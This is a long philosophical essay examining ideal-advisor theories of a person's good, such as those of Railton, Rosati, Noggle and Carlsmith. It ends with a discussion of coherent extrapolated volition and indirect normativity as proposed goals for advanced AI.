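Rosati's 1995 paper gives a reason to expect this kind of mismatch. A person's good must connect with what that person cares about. But the advisor has to understand every option fully, and understanding some options requires emotional capacities that the actual self may lack. Those capacities will probably affect what the advisor wants, so the actual self may have no reason to care about the advice.

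Norlin illustrates this with a person who freely points out their friends' faults. The advisor must empathize with the friends to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, and may then want the person to be gentler. But if the person lacks empathy, the advisor's wish may not move them, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self wants them to.

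If gentleness would help the blunt person keep friends they care about, they have a reason to listen to the advisor, but the advisor has only told them how to get something they already wanted. Rosati's objection concerns cases where the advisor recommends gentleness out of concern for other people's feelings, which the actual self doesn't share. The advice model doesn't remove the problem, since Railton himself admitted that A+ may be unable to set aside his own desires when he considers A.

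Norlin calls it an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted for them, but doesn't try to answer it. Most people probably would care to some extent. But a constitutive theory applies to everyone, so if Railton's requirement is correct, even a few people who could calmly and sensibly ignore their advisors would be a problem for it.

Rosati developed the requirement in "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996). The simplest version says that something can be good for a person only if they would care about it under some conditions, but this excludes almost nothing, since hypnosis could make someone care about nearly anything. Rosati therefore used a test with two levels. Something can be good for a person only if:

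1. there are conditions under which the person would care about it for their actual self, and
2. the person, thinking calmly and with the readily available information, would care about what they would want under those conditions.

The second-level test is whether the person accepts the conditions as authoritative. Lonnie's clear liquids pass easily, because even a thirsty, homesick Lonnie can see why he should care what he would want if he understood dehydration. Hypnosis fails, because few people care what they would want under hypnosis. The blunt person's case is less certain. They would value gentleness if they had more empathy, but might calmly deny that a more empathetic version of themselves has any special insight into how they should live.

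This test allows idealization but makes its authority depend on the person being advised. This makes the test attractive, but it is also a weakness. The blunt person may see no point in consulting an empathetic advisor precisely because they lack empathy. If their refusal settles the matter, that lack of empathy can prevent its own correction. If it doesn't, we must overrule them for a reason they would not accept, and the theory becomes alienating again. The test also relies on a modest idealization, because it defers to the person's calm self. Someone who distrusts calm could ask why that self should decide which conditions have authority.

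One can also reject the requirement altogether. Sarch (2010) considers Rosati's the most comprehensive case for internalism about a person's good, the view that nothing can intrinsically benefit people who are incapable of caring about it. He examines five of her arguments and concludes that none succeeds. This removes a good deal of support for the requirement without showing that it is false. Many people will be more certain that Ann's miserable family life does her no good than of any argument for or against internalism.

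### Noggle and the self

Noggle accepts that a person's good must matter to that person, and he explains how desire theorists ended up with such a remote advisor. In his example, Dave is lonely and would love a cat but has never thought of getting one, so the theory has to count what he would want with more information. It also has to allow for experience and training, and even for changes of character. Someone may be too impatient to appreciate being a parent, so the advisor has to consider parenthood from the point of view of a more patient person.

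It is hard to stop at this stage because we can't say which character traits are correct without assuming something about what enriches a life. A neutral advisor would therefore have to consider every option from the point of view of every personality and ideology the person could adopt. Noggle thinks he could conceivably become a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi, so his own advisor would have to consider what both would want.

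The neo-Nazi might be metaphysically the same person as Noggle, since he would have the same body and a continuous history. But Noggle finds him disgusting and can't identify with him. Noggle says that becoming this man would destroy his integrity, by which he means the concerns, values and commitments that make him who he is psychologically. On his view, we have to judge what is good for a person from a point of view they could occupy without losing their integrity.

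According to Noggle, theorists went wrong by treating well-being like truth. Truth is the same for everyone, so an inquirer can try to eliminate everything peculiar to their own point of view. But what makes people well off can differ from one person to another, and an advisor who eliminated everything peculiar to a person would have no basis for saying what was good for that person.

Going back to actual desires may not help. Dave has no desire for a cat, but on a theory of actual desires, a cat could still be good for him because it would satisfy his desire for companionship. Noggle replies that this makes far too many things good for a person. Someone who wants a minor political career could get one by converting to extreme racism and rising through the Ku Klux Klan. If anything that amounts to getting what you want is good for you, the conversion is good for this person. On Heathwood's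 theory, the cat is instead good for Dave because he would be attracted to its company once he had it. But the convert would be attracted to life in the Klan too, so Heathwood may have to accept that this life could be good for them.

Noggle's solution is to limit idealization. He pictures a person's beliefs and desires as a web. Near the centre are a few convictions, projects and values that support much of the rest, and that people can't imagine giving up without becoming somebody else. Passing wants, whims and everyday beliefs lie at the edge. Idealization may correct the edge freely but must leave the centre largely intact. Dave gets his cat, because learning a fact about cats doesn't threaten anything central to who he is, while the neo-Nazi's wishes no longer count.

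This also gives Noggle an answer to Enoch, who asked why a subjectivist should idealize at all. We correct a person's peripheral desires so that they better serve the central ones, which the person actually has. The corrected desires therefore don't have to track any independent good.

The hard cases are those where the problem lies in what is central to a person. Rosati suggested the example of a man, whom Noggle calls Randy, who has organized his life around Ayn Rand's philosophy and memorized *The Virtue of Selfishness*. Randy struggles to keep friends and badly wants to be less isolated. If selfishness and friendship are both central to him, correcting only what is peripheral won't help. Noggle says that Randy then has to ask what kind of person to be, which is like choosing between chess and checkers rather than choosing a good chess move. The rest of Randy's values can help him decide,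 so he doesn't need a standpoint entirely outside his own values.

Randy is lucky that one of his central values opposes the other. A woman whose upbringing taught her that her own needs don't matter may have built her life around this conviction. Noggle's limit would protect the conviction as it protects an honest person's honesty. He could say that giving it up would make her better off in some other sense, and he allows for ideals of a good life that go beyond well-being. But his account of well-being would still have least to offer the people most harmed by their central values.

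### Galaxy Joe

The monk and the neo-Nazi are recognizably human. In his essay on idealized values, Carlsmith argues that a fully informed self would be much stranger, because no human brain could hold that much information. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy.

Galaxy Joe shows Carlsmith his ideal world, in which intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny, mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something that no human concept describes. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz, but admits that he can't explain its appeal. Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, and galaxy Joe thinks the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe gravely warns him that this would be a ridiculously severe mistake.

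By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the procedure that produced galaxy Joe. On a straightforward full-information theory, he should therefore prefer the lights. But he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has become an alien who started out as Carlsmith. More explanation won't help, because he can't understand it.

Galaxy Joe started out as Carlsmith, but that may not give him authority over what is good for Carlsmith. We could presumably enlarge a dog's mind to the size of a galaxy too. Carlsmith asks whether someone thinking of having their dog Fido put down should consult a galaxy-brained former Fido. It seems strange to give this being much authority over what is good for Fido, even though it would remember being a dog. Perhaps humans are different because we can reflect on our values and want to understand more. This could explain why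 we consult improved versions of ourselves, but not why we should keep deferring to them once the improvements have taken them beyond anything we wanted.

An ideal self's origin in the actual person isn't enough to make its verdict that person's own good, since brainwashing also starts with the actual person. How the person changed seems to be what matters. Carlsmith considers the idea that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could have convinced you of anything, his convincing you of a particular view doesn't count for much in its favor. But people would also become attached to almost any home town or family they grew up with, and we don't usually think this makes the attachments illegitimate. Some dangerous ideas might also be persuasive only because of their content. So Carlsmith can use this test to identify some bad changes, but not to decide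 whether to trust galaxy Joe.

### A life that now repels her

We can test the possible replies on a single case. Marta is a trial lawyer who loves noise and argument, and the thought of living in a silent convent repels her. Suppose that if she entered one, she would be miserable for two years and then come to love it more than she ever loved the law. Her ideal advisor knows what this love is like and wants her to enter. Would entering the convent be good for Marta?

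Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the full-information account against Rosati. Rosati had argued that the account identifies people with their current motives and so can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be, since people's ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that we should count personal ideals among a person's motives. This reply works well if Marta secretly wishes she were more patient and less combative. The convent would then serve something she already cares about, and her advisor's enthusiasm for it would no longer seem alien.

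If Marta has no such ideal, Beaulieu needs his other argument, that informed judgments keep their authority because the changes full information would make to a person's motives are beneficial. Learning to love silence may well be beneficial, but it is hard to say by what standard. If it is beneficial because the informed Marta is glad of it, then turning altruists into egoists could be beneficial too, since a novel could do that and leave them equally glad. If loving silence is better for her whatever she thinks of it, her good no longer depends on her desires. If we judge the change by her present desires, it looks like a loss.

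Noggle would ask where Marta's distaste comes from. If she wrongly thinks nuns are idle all day, her distaste rests on a peripheral belief, and the theory should correct it. But if she has built her life on the conviction that people must fight injustice loudly and in public, she can't identify with the contented nun, and the nun's wishes don't bear on Marta's well-being. She can still consider becoming a nun, but she would have to decide on moral grounds or because she admires that way of living. Rosati's test leaves more to Marta, who can calmly ask herself whether she cares what she would want if she had learned to love silence. Two people with Marta's values might answer differently.

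Limiting idealization in these ways prevents the advisor from imposing a life on Marta, but it also makes it harder to say whether a change of values left her better off. Suppose that she enters the convent on an impulse and, ten years later, loves her life there. It is hard to deny that her life is now going well. Noggle can agree, since her central values have changed and the convent suits the new ones. But people facing a choice like Marta's often want to know whether they would gain or lose by changing. Noggle can't easily answer that for Marta, because neither the lawyer's point of view nor the nun's has authority over the other.

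In 2020 Steven Wall and David Sobel proposed giving resonance a smaller role. Sobel had spent much of his career defending subjectivism, but he and Wall assume that some things are objectively good for people, and ask whether such things must appeal to a person to benefit them. Friendship may have to, because enjoying a friend's company is part of friendship. But playing the violin can develop someone's talent and sharpen their appreciation of music even if they never enjoy it. Wall and Sobel think that a child who will dislike whatever her parents make her do is still better off doing something worthwhile than something worthless.

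They also argue against people who believe in objective goods but still want every benefit to resonate. A stricter requirement would say that if you value one thing more than another, the thing you value less can't be better for you. Nobody who takes objective goods seriously can accept this, because those goods could then only break ties between things we value equally. But being told that something you value less is better for you seems no less alienating than being told that something you don't value at all does you some good. So anyone who rejects the stricter requirement has little reason to insist on the weaker one, that you must value whatever benefits you. This argument seems strong against people who accept objective goods, but a full subjectivist can keep both requirements.

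Wall and Sobel think that attitudes matter. Loving something worthwhile increases the benefit of having it, and in matters of taste a person's preferences determine what is better for them. It would be absurd to tell someone who much prefers one whisky that another tastes much better *for them*. Wall and Sobel also hold that a life is good for the person living it only if it is acceptable from both the objective and the subjective points of view. Enough suffering can ruin a life full of achievement, and a pointless or debased life isn't good however much the person living it enjoys it.

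On this theory, if contemplation and learning are objectively valuable, the convent may do Marta some good even during the first two years, though her misery may outweigh the benefit. When she comes to love the life, it becomes much better for her. We reach this result without asking whether the nun is really Marta or whether an advisor has authority over her. But the result depends entirely on the assumption about objective goods, so we can't use it to defend Railton's theory. Wall and Sobel would have to judge the case differently if Marta had come to love something worthless.

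### Advice without authority

Carlsmith describes a friend who was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend was assuming he would have to accept this self's values. He could instead reject them, along with the parts of himself that led to them. If he would become like Voldemort under conditions he had considered ideal, that is just one more fact about him, and he has to decide what to do about it. Carlsmith says this would be true even if every idealization procedure gave the same result.

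He still finds imaginary advisors useful. One is a ghost version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see how his actions affect other people. The ghost isn't much cleverer than he is and can't alter its own mind, which makes him trust it more. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then imagines letting the ghost copy itself, experiment on its mind and eventually build a whole civilization. He still wishes the ghosts well, but as they become harder to understand, he grows less confident in their values and would have to choose whether to defer to them.

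This is incompatible with using the advisor constitutively, because if Marta can reject her advisor's verdict without making any mistake, the verdict can't be what makes the convent good for her. Carlsmith still accepts that people make mistakes about how to get what they already value, so someone who wants water and reaches for the bleach should listen to a better-informed self. Marta should listen too, since her advisor can tell her how miserable the first two years would be and how happy she would be afterwards. But on Carlsmith's view she can believe all this and still decide to remain a lawyer without making a mistake.

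## Would an ideal self give good advice to the actual one?

Marta could dismiss her advisor's advice because the advisor loves a life that repels her. But advice can also go wrong between people who value the same things. A champion swimmer may be a poor coach for a beginner because she has forgotten how frightening deep water is and plans lessons that only a champion could finish. An ideal advisor differs from the actual self in knowledge, abilities and standards, and any of these differences can make its advice unsuitable.

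The advice model avoids the simplest problems, those caused by the conditional fallacy. But an advisor can still want something for the actual self that isn't good for them.

### Better off dead

In his 1994 paper, Sobel worried that an advisor who had known perfection might conclude that its ordinary counterpart was so limited that it would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and crazy88 compare this to how we might think of our own life after an accident left us with severe brain damage. We might be unable to judge that life fairly because we would keep comparing it with the one we had before. They accept that death is sometimes best for a person. The worry is that the advisor would recommend it only because the person's life is so much worse than the advisor's own.

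That comparison alone doesn't produce the verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a life scores 0 if it is no better or worse for someone than being dead, and that the actual self's life scores 60 and the advisor's 1,000. If the advisor measures both options against its own life, living falls 940 short and dying falls 1,000 short, so living is still better. Even if the advisor counted every loss double, living would score −1,880 and dying −2,000.

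The advisor must therefore be doing something else. It might score the person's life relative to its own, which gives −940, but leave death at 0 instead of scoring it the same way. Or its standard for a life worth living may have risen, so that it now considers any life that scores below 200 worse than nothing.

Yudkowsky replies to the lopsided comparison in a comment on their post. He suspects that the objection rests on a known human tendency to judge outcomes as gains or losses from one's current position, with a loss typically hurting about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. Experimenters can exploit this tendency to lead people into circular preferences, so any procedure that makes a person's preferences coherent already has to replace judgments about gains and losses with judgments about the outcomes themselves. Yudkowsky would then give the advisor an accurate model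 of the original person. The advisor would stop seeing that person's present condition as a terrible fall, and would know how much joy an improvement would bring them.

An advisor needs consistent preferences and accurate knowledge of the person anyway, so this repair isn't ad hoc. But it assumes that the advisor's low opinion of the person's life comes from how the advisor compares lives, when it could come from what the advisor values. Suppose a mathematician has always said she would rather die than live without understanding anything difficult. After an accident she can no longer do mathematics, but she enjoys her garden and her sister's visits. An advisor could predict this enjoyment perfectly, compare outcomes without any special dread of loss, and still think her life isn't worth living.

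We could require the advisor to use the actual self's own standard. That would protect the injured mathematician, who is glad to be alive. It would help less with someone in a deep depression who thinks her life is worthless, because we would want a better-informed self to correct her. So we need to say which changes of standard are corrections. An epistemic theory can use other evidence to decide, such as how people feel about their lives after they recover, but a constitutive theory can't.

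Another commenter on the post thinks Sobel has mistaken what the advisor would recommend. If the advisor's existence is so much better, the obvious advice is to raise the actual self to the same level. The commenter says this should always be possible, because someone must already have done it to create the advisor. This argument assumes that the advisor really exists and that the person can go through the same process. In the theories, the advisor is hypothetical, and nobody can yet live a thousand lives to find out what they are like. Even if being raised to the advisor's level is the best option, a person who can't have it still needs the advisor to rank living against dying, which is what Sobel was asking about.

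An ideal advisor needn't feel contempt for the actual person, but it might. Its authority is supposed to come from being a version of that person, and people do sometimes despise what they used to be. The writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, dismisses the contemptuous advisor as an obvious anthropomorphism. A parliament of ideal selves might not solve the problem, as Muehlhauser and crazy88 admit, since every delegate could look down on the person they represent.

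### Knowledge that spoils a motive

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard described people whose motives would get worse if they knew more. One is an honest civil servant who isn't tempted by bribes, but would want to take one if he vividly pictured everything the money could buy. What he pictured would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that honesty was a mistake. The diner who loses her appetite by picturing digestion is a milder case.

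Arneson (1999), in *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, points out that Gibbard was discussing Brandt's analysis and not an ideal-advisor theory. Brandt looks to what the civil servant himself would want after the treatment, and he would want the bribe. An ideal advisor, by contrast, forms a wish about someone else, the man who is still honest. The advisor might think him lucky and hope he never finds out what he is missing, but the advisor might also be so taken with the money that it wants him to have the bribe. In a note, Shemmer reports Rosati's more general point that becoming fully informed changes a person so much that we can't be sure it doesn't introduce repugnant traits.

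Railton, who set moral value aside, could accept that the bribe would be good for the civil servant. But some cases have nothing to do with wrongdoing. A nurse might find her work deeply satisfying, while her advisor knows vividly what each of her patients has suffered and has become numb from it. The advisor can no longer see anything attractive in nursing and wants her to do something else, even though the nurse isn't numb and her work is going well.

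The best reply is to require the advisor to imagine the good and bad parts of a choice equally vividly. The civil servant's advisor should imagine the years of worrying about discovery as vividly as the holidays, and the nurse's advisor should imagine the satisfaction of her work as she feels it. I expect this would deal with many of the cases, but not all. Some bribes are very unlikely to be discovered, and an advisor who has gone numb may know exactly how satisfied the nurse is and no longer care.

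Another remedy is to limit the information, as Brandt did, to what was available in the person's own day. Don Loeb objected in 1995 that this limit leads to an "implausibly relativized" account of a person's good. In the 1920s, for example, some doctors recommended radium water as a tonic, and a patient with the best information then available might well have wanted it, even though it was bad for them.

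Excluding only the corrupting facts would make a constitutive theory circular. We call the civil servant's daydreams corrupting because they make him want something worse, and the theory is supposed to define what is worse.

### Why the advisor should want the person's good

Even an advisor with unspoiled motives may not care about the actual self's good. Stipulating benevolence would make the definition of a person's good circular, so the concern has to come from somewhere else. Shemmer imagines an informed self who wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual self. We would conclude that the informed self perversely wants his actual self to suffer, not that hard work is good for the actual self.

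Even an advisor with good motives might want a life for the actual self that would be bad for that person. As Arneson says, a perfectly moral and altruistic life could be hell for the person living it, full of horrible headaches and ending in an early and painful death. When a friend has a baby and we wish the child a good life, we don't mean a life like that. But a very conscientious advisor might want such a life for the actual self because it would do so much for other people. The problem of self-sacrifice, which Overvold raised against informed-desire theories, therefore also affects ideal-advisor theories, since an advisor can want the actual self to make sacrifices.

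Arneson once proposed a restriction that might help. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) discusses his earlier view, which counted only the self-interested preferences a person would have after ideal deliberation. This excludes the conscientious advisor's wish. But if a self-interested preference is one that aims at the person's own good, the definition is circular again. We could avoid mentioning the person's good by counting only wishes about their own life, but that would include too much, since a wish to spend one's life nursing plague victims is about one's own life and may still be a sacrifice.

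To avoid the circle, Shemmer requires the informed self to respect the actual self's autonomy. The informed self shouldn't give advice that the actual self could never reasonably accept. The actual self needn't understand the reasons for the advice, but the advice is an imposition unless someone they have good reason to trust could understand those reasons, at least in principle.

This requirement affects what the informed self can want. Suppose a man is about to drink what he thinks is gin, but the glass holds bitter lemonade, which he dislikes. If his informed self simply wants him to stop wanting the drink, it wants his desires to change for no reason he could recognize. Shemmer thinks it would be crazy to wish this on someone in an ordinary case. If it wants him to have the desires that would suit him once he knew everything, it treats him as if he were already the informed self, and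 the theory no longer distinguishes what is good for him from what is good for the informed self. The remaining possibility is that it wants him to change his mind after learning that his informed self wants him to, provided there is a justification he could trust.

Shemmer considers this the only coherent version of Railton's theory. It works when the glass contains petrol, because evidence could convince the man that it does and he already wants to stay alive. It works badly for tastes. In another of Shemmer's examples, someone in the mood for an action film goes to the latest Bond film and has a terrible time. His informed self knows he would have loved a good drama, but couldn't have given him a reason to change his plans, because the Bond film was a good action film. The theory therefore doesn't imply that the drama would have been better for him, although it would have been.

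Shemmer may be too quick to conclude this. The man presumably wanted an enjoyable evening as well as an action film, and if his informed self had been right about the last twenty films, he would have had a good reason to listen. Shemmer objects that this relies on a desire for pleasure, when desire theorists had hoped to explain pleasure in terms of desire. But the man can want not to be bored without having any theory of pleasure. On this reply, though, his reason to listen comes mostly from his actual desires, and his informed self only predicts what he will enjoy.

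The forecast helps less in Shemmer's last case, a bigot who hates homosexuals. His informed self came to respect a gay man after two weeks stranded with him on an island, and now thinks the bigot's prejudices keep him from being happy. Most readers will agree with the informed self. But the bigot would conclude that his informed self had lost his mind on the island, and he distrusts everyone who could tell him otherwise. A requirement that protects people from a perverse or fanatical advisor also stops a good advisor from helping someone whose outlook is the problem.

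### Professor Procrastinate

An advisor may want the right things for someone and still recommend a plan that only the advisor could carry out. In the best-known case of this kind, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in 1986, Professor Procrastinate must decide whether to accept an invitation to review a book. Nobody could review it better. He could accept and write the review, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, someone else will write a passable review.

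The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the example to a 1978 paper by Holly Smith and sets out the two main answers. Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best series of actions he can perform. Actualists say he should decline, because accepting would actually turn out worse than declining. Both sides can agree about what he is able to do and what he will do, but they disagree about whether his future failure affects what he should do now.

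Although the debate is mostly about moral obligation, we can ask the same question about Procrastinate's own good. Suppose the review would revive his career, and failing to deliver it would humiliate him:

| Course of action | Value for Procrastinate |
|---|---|
| Accept and write the review | 10 |
| Decline | 4 |
| Accept and never write it | −6 |

Accepting begins the best plan on the list, but for someone who is certain not to finish, it is the worst thing to do. If he has a probability *p* of finishing, the expected value of accepting is:

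10*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 16*p* − 6

Suppose declining is worth 4 to Procrastinate, accepting and finishing is worth 10, and accepting without finishing is worth −6. Accepting is then better than declining only if *p*, his chance of finishing, is above 0.625. If his chance is one in five, accepting is worth −2.8 and he should decline, even though an advisor with perfect willpower would be sure of getting 10 in his place.

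Christopher Woodard has a similar example, in which Smith would benefit from a trip but is afraid of flying. If she buys a plane ticket, she won't board the plane. This seems clearly relevant to whether she should buy the ticket. Possibilists can reply that she ought to buy it and fly, but that given that she won't fly, she ought not to buy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes intuitions about such cases as mixed, but Smith needs the second piece of advice when she is deciding whether to buy the ticket.

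Railton's definition doesn't clearly choose between these views. His advisor knows all about the actual self's psychology, including that Procrastinate will procrastinate. But it could want him to accept and write the review, and it could also want him to decline. Jackson and Pargetter thought that both "oughts" were true. In a passage that the philosopher Richard Chappell quotes in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they explain why this isn't a contradiction. Procrastinate ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it, that reason would no longer hold, and he would have done everything he ought to do. They also say, in a passage Chappell quotes in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), that the answer depends on which set of options we are asking about.

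Presumably a good advisor would tell Procrastinate to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman replied that good advice needn't be true. If a contrary child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left. Douglas Portmore similarly argued that we should advise Procrastinate to decline, since that is the best *we* can do, but that it doesn't follow that he should decline.

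In *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009), Chappell answers by asking what a benevolent spectator would prefer, rather than what the advisor says. Anyone who knew Procrastinate's faults would be exasperated to see him accept. This answer suits ideal-advisor theories particularly well, because they define a person's good by what the advisor wants, not by what it would be useful for the advisor to say.

Portmore also objected that actualism panders to people's vices, but Chappell thinks this misrepresents the view. If Procrastinate can do something now that would make him write the review, such as promising a colleague a draft every Friday, then under actualism he should accept the review and make the promise. He just shouldn't count on efforts that he can't bring about now. This seems right, although in practice it is hard to know what someone can bring about. A person who hears that they never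 finish anything may believe it and stop trying, which is partly why the forecast then comes true.

An ideal-advisor theory can avoid much of this trouble by separating the question of which outcomes would be good for Procrastinate from the question of what he should do next. Railton's phrase "to want, or to pursue" conflates the two. Writing the review would be the best outcome for him even if accepting the invitation would be a bad decision. Timmerman and Yishai Cohen, who have defended a hybrid of actualism and possibilism, make a comparable separation for morality. Their practical "ought" takes a person's shortcomings into account, and it can apply to a wrong act now if that act would prevent a worse one later.

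### What a better definition can fix

Procrastinate's habits are facts about him, so we can deal with his case by requiring the advisor to take them as given when it considers his next step. Yudkowsky's model of the original person works the same way, because how someone would feel about an improvement is also a fact about them. The other mismatches between advisor and person recur each time we redefine the advisor. To decide when a life is worth living, which knowledge corrupts, or what counts as being on a person's side, the advisor needs a view about what is good for the person, and a constitutive theory can't supply one in advance.

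The successful repairs may also make the advisor unnecessary. A commenter on Gwern's post, torekp, suggests that we might learn why informed people come to want certain things, such as fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy, and then "kick away the ladder" of informed advisors. If we already know Procrastinate's habits, what he enjoys and how each choice would turn out, we can often work out what would be good for him from those facts. Imagining an advisor may still help us notice a fact we had missed, but the advisor's desire for something may not add to the reasons for it.

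## What have AI systems been asked to do for a person's idealized self?

A theory of a person's good can be true even if nobody could use it to make a decision, but someone building an AI needs more than that, because the AI has to act. Yudkowsky illustrates this with chess in a comment on the post by Muehlhauser and crazy88. A philosophy student tells a programmer that a chess computer should make good moves, meaning moves that are wise, well informed and never regretted. This is correct but doesn't help the programmer, who needs a test that a computer can run, such as whether a series of moves ends in checkmate. With such a test, the programmer can define perfect play and look for ways to approximate it, even if no computer is fast enough to search every possible game.

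Ideal-advisor theories attracted Yudkowsky because they seem to offer a starting point for helping people. They start with how a person makes decisions, then add true information and more time for thought. A machine might be able to approximate this process.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In what he called poetic terms, CEV is what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be and had "grown up farther together". He proposed that the AI act where these wishes agree, and that it extrapolate them in the way we would want.

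Less poetically, the procedure has roughly five steps:

1. The AI observes a person and builds a model that predicts their decisions.
2. It separates what the person ultimately wants from what the person believes about the world.
3. It replaces the person's beliefs with its own, more accurate ones.
4. It runs the corrected model for longer, so that the model can consider more arguments and learn more about itself.
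5. It does the same for other people, and acts on what the results have in common.

If the AI stopped after the first step, it would correctly predict that a thirsty person will drink the glass of bleach. After the third step, the model chooses water.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on a reference website about AI alignment, gives a more everyday example. A friend asks you for orange juice, but you find only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice, so you have extrapolated their wish by adding one fact.

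The entry also describes extrapolating what a person wants by giving them new arguments or more self-knowledge. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to societies. Someone else campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes they are acting out of kindness. If they could read a printout of their emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change their mind.

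These cases are more demanding for the AI than the lemonade case. Your friend still gets something to drink, but the avenger loses something they may have wanted for its own sake. Arbital also lists greater self-control among the changes, and acknowledges that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. For example, should a desire to live austerely override a desire to overeat, or the reverse?

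The second step may be the hardest to carry out. Yudkowsky expects an accurate model of human decisions to be very messy, and doubts that giving the model unlimited knowledge or running it forward in time would be enough to produce consistent advice. People's preferences can even be circular. Suppose someone picks onion pizza over pineapple, pineapple over mushroom, and mushroom over onion. No consistent ranking fits these choices, but we can still help them choose a pizza. Arbital suggests offering all three at once, finding out which they would enjoy most, or letting them choose their own toppings and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous. We could also work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If their answer depended heavily on how we explained this, we could go back to one of the simpler methods.

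We shouldn't give a vegetarian pepperoni just because it would taste best to them. Their principles count for more than their enjoyment here, but the entry gives no general rule for when that is so.

In the fifth step, the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. Nearly everyone would presumably still object to a machine that turned them into paperclips, however much they learned, so the AI should prevent that. People might disagree about pizza toppings forever, so the AI should leave toppings alone. If their wishes didn't cohere about anything, then according to Arbital, the designers probably chose a silly way of extrapolating and should think again. They couldn't safely do this very often, because after a dozen failed attempts, the first version to pass would probably still have flaws, all of them hidden.

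Even advocates of CEV don't recommend it for anyone's first advanced AI. Arbital calls it a goal for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target, and suggests starting with an AI that performs a limited task.

### One person at a time

Personal CEV applies the procedure to one individual and omits the comparison with other people. Muehlhauser and crazy88 focus on it because working out what humanity would want may first require working out what each person would want. In a variant that Nick Tarleton described in 2010, the AI extrapolates each person separately, and the extrapolated people then negotiate a goal for the superintelligence. This version of CEV for humanity therefore fails if personal CEV fails.

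Muehlhauser and crazy88 also distinguish an idealized self from an extrapolated one. An idealized self is defined by its qualities, such as knowing every fact and making no errors in logic, while an extrapolated self is defined by a process that begins with the actual person, such as ten more years of study. An extrapolated self doesn't have to be ideal in any way, and a badly chosen process could make it worse than the original. CEV uses extrapolation, which guarantees some continuity with the actual person. But the case of the galaxy-brained dog suggested that starting from someone isn't enough to give a later self authority over them.

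### Choosing a method instead of a goal

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is an example of what Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in which designers specify a way for an AI to find out what its goals should be instead of giving it a list of goals.

Designers have a good reason not to give an AI a fixed list of values. The philosopher William Frankena listed dozens of things that people value for their own sake, beginning with life, consciousness and activity, but Arbital points out that his list is certainly incomplete. A superintelligence that pursued only what was on the list might destroy something its designers had forgotten to include. The designers' values might also be wrong. Arbital suggests that if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence, they might have told it to maximize glorious deaths in battle. An AI that looked for what the Greeks would have wanted after learning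 more could have spared later generations from that mistake.

People may also find it easier to agree on a method than on a goal. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, and neither would be happy with a figure halfway between. But they could both accept an AI that weighed the evidence by the rules of probability, since each expects it to arrive at their own figure.

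The comparison works only if there is an answer independent of the procedure, as there is for the electron. On a constitutive theory there isn't one. If two people discovered that different procedures would favour their different values, they would therefore have as much reason to argue about the procedure as about the values.

In a 2012 essay, *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to define an AI's goal exactly. He defined it as whatever a particular person would eventually write down after reflecting in a simulated environment with the help of an enormously powerful computer. The AI could never run the whole simulation, but it could reason about how it would probably turn out. This gives the AI a definite goal to approximate, though the person might not write down anything worth pursuing.

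### Can CEV survive the objections to ideal advisors?

Muehlhauser and crazy88 argue that personal CEV may survive objections that would defeat an ideal-advisor theory. Most such theories define a person's good by the advisor's verdicts, so one clearly wrong verdict is enough to refute them. Personal CEV is a technique for helping an AI learn what is good for someone "to some reasonable but not necessarily perfect level of accuracy", so it can be wrong about some cases and still be good enough.

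The argument is right about techniques, but it is less clear what this technique is supposed to estimate. An AI's rough calculation could estimate what the full extrapolation would produce. The full extrapolation could also estimate something that is good for the person for other reasons, and only this second possibility protects the extrapolation from criticism. In chess, a program's judgment of a position estimates how perfect play would turn out, but perfect play isn't an estimate of anything further, and a faster computer wouldn't help if the rules didn't define winning.

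Yudkowsky's own philosophy seems to fit the first possibility. Arbital presents extrapolated volition as a theory of what "right" means: to ask what is right is to ask what an idealized version of yourself would want. The theory concerns rightness rather than personal good, but it treats the idealized self as the standard and not merely as evidence. Someone who accepts it can therefore excuse an AI for miscalculating what the idealized self would want, but can't excuse a flaw in the extrapolation itself as a mistaken estimate of some further standard. Muehlhauser and crazy88 don't say what else personal CEV might be estimating, so it is worth checking how well their defence answers each objection.

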